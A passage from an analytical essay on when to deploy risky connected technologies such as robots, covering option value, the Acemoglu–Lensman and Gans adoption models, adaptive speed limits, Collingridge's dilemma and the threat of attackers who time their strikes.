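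The first term is the expected payoff to an owner who learns the truth before picking the better use, and the second is the expected payoff to an owner who must choose based on today's averages. Choosing after learning is never worse on average, so option value is never negative. If the owner will learn nothing, the two terms are equal and waiting has no option value. Fisher also shows that the formula is equivalent to one economists use to value a firm's right to postpone building a factory.

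### A two-period example

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a country can deploy a new kind of connected robot now or decide one period later. The robots bring benefits of 10 in each period. They have a 5 per cent chance of being hazardous, perhaps because they share a flaw that an attacker will exploit. If so, any robots in use in the second period do harm of 300, because nobody can withdraw them in time.

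| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 − 15 = 5 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 |
| Deploy now, learn the truth and withdraw hazardous robots in time | 10 + 9.5 = 19.5 |
| Deploy 1 per cent now, learn the truth, then decide about the rest | About 9.5 |

Deploying now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test because its value, 5, is positive. Waiting is still better if the country learns the truth in the meantime, because the country gives up 10 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 14.5 in the second. If it learns nothing, waiting is worse than deploying now, because deploying later would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the country would never deploy and would gain nothing.

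With learning, waiting is better once the probability of a hazard exceeds about 3.4 per cent, the point at which 20 − 300p equals 10(1 − p). At 2 per cent, deploying now is worth 14 and waiting is worth 9.8. Option value is still positive, at 5.8, but it doesn't make up for the benefits lost by waiting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) criticised another economist for confusing option value with the overall gain from waiting, which can be negative.

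The fourth row shows that the choice depends heavily on whether deployment can be reversed. If the country will learn after one period whether the robots are hazardous, whether it deploys or waits, deploying now is better as long as it has more than about a 31 per cent chance of withdrawing hazardous robots in time. If tests during the wait would catch only half of all hazards, waiting is worth 2.25, less than deploying now. The tests would have to catch about 69 per cent of hazards to make waiting the better choice.

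People seem to follow this logic at least roughly. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will commit less today. However, their experimental subjects did not face the lobbying that a government would.

### Gradual adoption, sector by sector

A country can also deploy a technology in some sectors before others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. They wrote with generative AI in mind, but the model applies to any technology that meets its assumptions.

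Acemoglu and Lensman model a new technology that may turn out to have harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. After a disaster, each sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's productivity, so a more capable technology does more harm. Total damage also grows with the number of sectors using it, and some sectors can't switch back to the old technology. Society learns about the danger gradually, and each year without a disaster lowers its estimate of the chance of one.

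If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt it when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

N and O are what the sector can produce each year with the new and old technologies, and G and g are the growth rates of those amounts. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the probability that the technology is the kind that leads to a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the probability that the sector couldn't switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, where δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

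In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of a disaster at 20 per cent, its average arrival time at 20 years and the chance of a sector being stuck with the new technology at one half. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

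If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The better technology should spread more slowly because its faster growth also makes the eventual damage larger. Solving the condition for individual sectors shows that the delay falls on the dangerous ones. The safest sector should adopt after about 9 years instead of 18, and the most dangerous after about 59 instead of 43.

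These dates depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The discount rate in the example is 4 per cent, so raising growth from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent multiplies the weight on future damage by seven. The model stops working if growth reaches the discount rate, so it cannot be applied to the explosive growth that some forecasters expect from AI. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth should speed up adoption instead.

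Private firms adopt too early in the model because they count only the damage they suffer themselves. In one version of the example, a firm in the most dangerous sector counts damage of about 2.2 times its output instead of 5 times, and adopts after roughly 30 years instead of 43. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, because a sector that does great harm to others may do little to itself. For example, the owners of the webcams used in the attack on Dyn noticed nothing.

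A tax on using the technology can correct this if officials set a separate rate for each sector, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore. A single rate for all sectors slows adoption but can't change its order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a simpler rule that lets sectors below some level of potential harm adopt freely and bars the others until a set date. They prove that such a rule can always improve on no regulation when firms ignore part of the damage.

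For connected machines, such a rule might allow robot vacuum cleaners but delay police robots and large grid inverters. Halving the chance of being stuck halves the right side of the condition, which would justify ending the delay sooner. A city that keeps ordinary lorries and people who can drive them could therefore safely adopt driverless lorries earlier.

### Learning through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans objects that some harms are discovered only when people use a technology. In his two-period model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of potential users who have adopted the technology, so regulators learn nothing by waiting if no one adopts it.

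Suppose that hazardous robots do harm of 300 in each period, including the first, and that the probability of a hazard is still 5 per cent. Deploying them everywhere for one period has an expected value of 10 − 15 = −5. But full deployment reveals whether the robots are hazardous, and if people can then withdraw them, the second period has an expected value of 9.5. The total is 4.5, so a regulator should accept an expected loss in the first period to learn whether there is a hazard.

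Gans compares the best rate of adoption in the first period with what it would be if regulators could learn nothing.

| How regulators learn | If adoption can be reversed | If adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower if the technology already looked worthwhile, and possibly faster if it did not |
| From laboratory tests or the passage of time | No change | Slower or unchanged if the technology already looked worthwhile, otherwise no change |

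When adoption is irreversible and the technology already looks worthwhile, learning from use also favours a slower start, so Gans's result doesn't overturn the case for caution in general.

The case for slower adoption depends heavily on how large a rollout must be to reveal a hazard. Fisher and Hanemann describe an earlier version of this dispute, in which one economist assumed that any development at all would reveal everything. If that were true of robots, a trial of 1 per cent would be nearly as good as waiting and learning the truth without deploying any, as the last row of the two-period example shows. If the chance of discovery equals the share deployed, as Gans assumes, the same trial would have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the hazard. Its expected value would be only 0.05, because the country would still be too uncertain to deploy more. The best first step would be to deploy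 about 84 per cent of the robots, with an expected value of 5.3, barely better than deploying them all.

Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental questions could be answered without development. Drilling is the way to find out whether there is oil off California, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting it down. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for many physical products but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology.

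Tests on a single connected machine can reveal some of its risks, but not all. Ruter needed only one Yutong bus to find that the maker could access its power supply, and a laboratory can measure a robot's grip. Only a large fleet could have produced the surge of requests for help that delayed Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. It also takes years of use to learn how quickly people forget how to do a job by hand. For these machines, the evidence favours testing before deployment for ways to seize control of them, and using limited fleets to study the other risks. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments rather than a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

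### A limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns both as it expands a technology and as time passes, and that can't reverse an expansion. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about harm to others or gain more than others if the technology succeeds.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology by each date if it were in charge and had only its own information. It forbids the firm to go further, lets it go slower without penalty, and revises the limit as new evidence arrives. They prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however strongly it favours risk within the model's assumptions.

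The proof relies on the fact that a firm keener on risk than society would stay below the limit only for a good reason, such as bad news from its own tests or the prospect of learning more soon. Society would want to hold back for the same reason, so the firm's extra knowledge can only help. The regulator also has no incentive to abandon the policy later, which matters if a company expects officials to give way once it has built its factories.

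A regulator could limit how many connected robots one update channel may reach. The limit might start at 10,000 and double each year that independent experts fail to break in, reaching 320,000 after five doublings. If the experts succeeded, the limit would stay the same until the maker fixed the flaw. The extra time would also let engineers remove dangers while the fleet is still small, a benefit that Koh and Sanguanmoo include in an extension of their model.

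The guarantee assumes that the maker never gains from an outcome that harms society, though it may lose less than others do. A maker that served a hostile government could gain from sabotage, and might expand as fast as the limit allowed because it knew about a hidden flaw. The guarantee wouldn't cover such a maker, so a regulator would still need limits on suppliers.

### Collingridge's dilemma

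In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a difficulty that applies to all these policies. He argued that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, before anyone knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Huawei equipment in rural American phone networks fits this pattern, since refusing it at the start would have been far simpler than removing it later. Humanoid robots are still at the early stage, so there is little evidence about what a large fleet would do.

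Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that if governments wait until AI's risks and benefits are unmistakable before they start building the capacity to act, the time for proportionate action will probably have passed. Gans adds that a regulator who discovers a harm may have no other design ready to replace the one in use. He favours funding alternatives in advance, even if one design dominates the market. For robots, this could mean paying for wired charging stations that check updates, while most makers still send updates by radio.

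Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. The two-period example shows how much this can be worth when using the robots reveals the truth. If there were a way to withdraw them that had an even chance of working in time, the value of deploying them now would rise from 5 to 12.25, compared with 9.5 for waiting. A country could therefore deploy sooner if it first paid for hardware switches, working substitutes and separate networks. These measures are much cheaper to build in from the start than to add later, so the country would have to require them before it knew whether it needed them.

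### Rivals and attackers

None of the three adoption models includes a rival country that refuses to wait. In the two-period example, waiting and learning is worth 4.5 more than deploying now. If the country would lose more than that from a rival's head start, in trade or in military strength, it should deploy at once. But the rival's robots may reveal the hazard, and the waiting country could then learn from them without risking its own. This would work for public failures such as crashes, but it would work badly for security flaws, which a rival would try to keep secret.

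The models also assume that time or use will reveal whether a technology is dangerous, but an attacker can choose when to act. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without harm is evidence that the technology is safe. That inference is reasonable for a side effect that could appear at any time, but less so for an intruder who has captured some machines and is waiting to capture more.

Suppose half of the 20 per cent starting probability comes from ordinary hazards and half from an attacker who will strike only once every sector has adopted the technology. After 20 quiet years, the probability of a disaster is still about 15 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if it all came from ordinary hazards. It never falls below 11 per cent, however long the calm lasts, because the lack of an attack before full adoption is not evidence that there is no attacker. Regulators who relied on the quiet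 record would eventually allow full adoption, and any such attacker could then strike.

Small trials have the same weakness, because an attacker who knew of a valuable flaw would be unlikely to waste it on a trial fleet of 1,000 robots. A regulator can address this by hiring people to attack the trial fleet as hard as they can. If they failed to capture it, that would be better evidence of safety than years without an apparent attack, though they could still have missed a flaw.

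When machines can be attacked, harm can also depend on scale in a way that Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves out. In their model, damage rises steadily as more sectors adopt, but in the Manhattan simulations the street network held together until the number of stopped cars reached a threshold. Where engineers can estimate such a threshold, a country has little reason to keep deployment far below it. It could deploy quickly up to a safe margin, then stop until the machines were on separate networks. The threshold would be much lower for armed robots.
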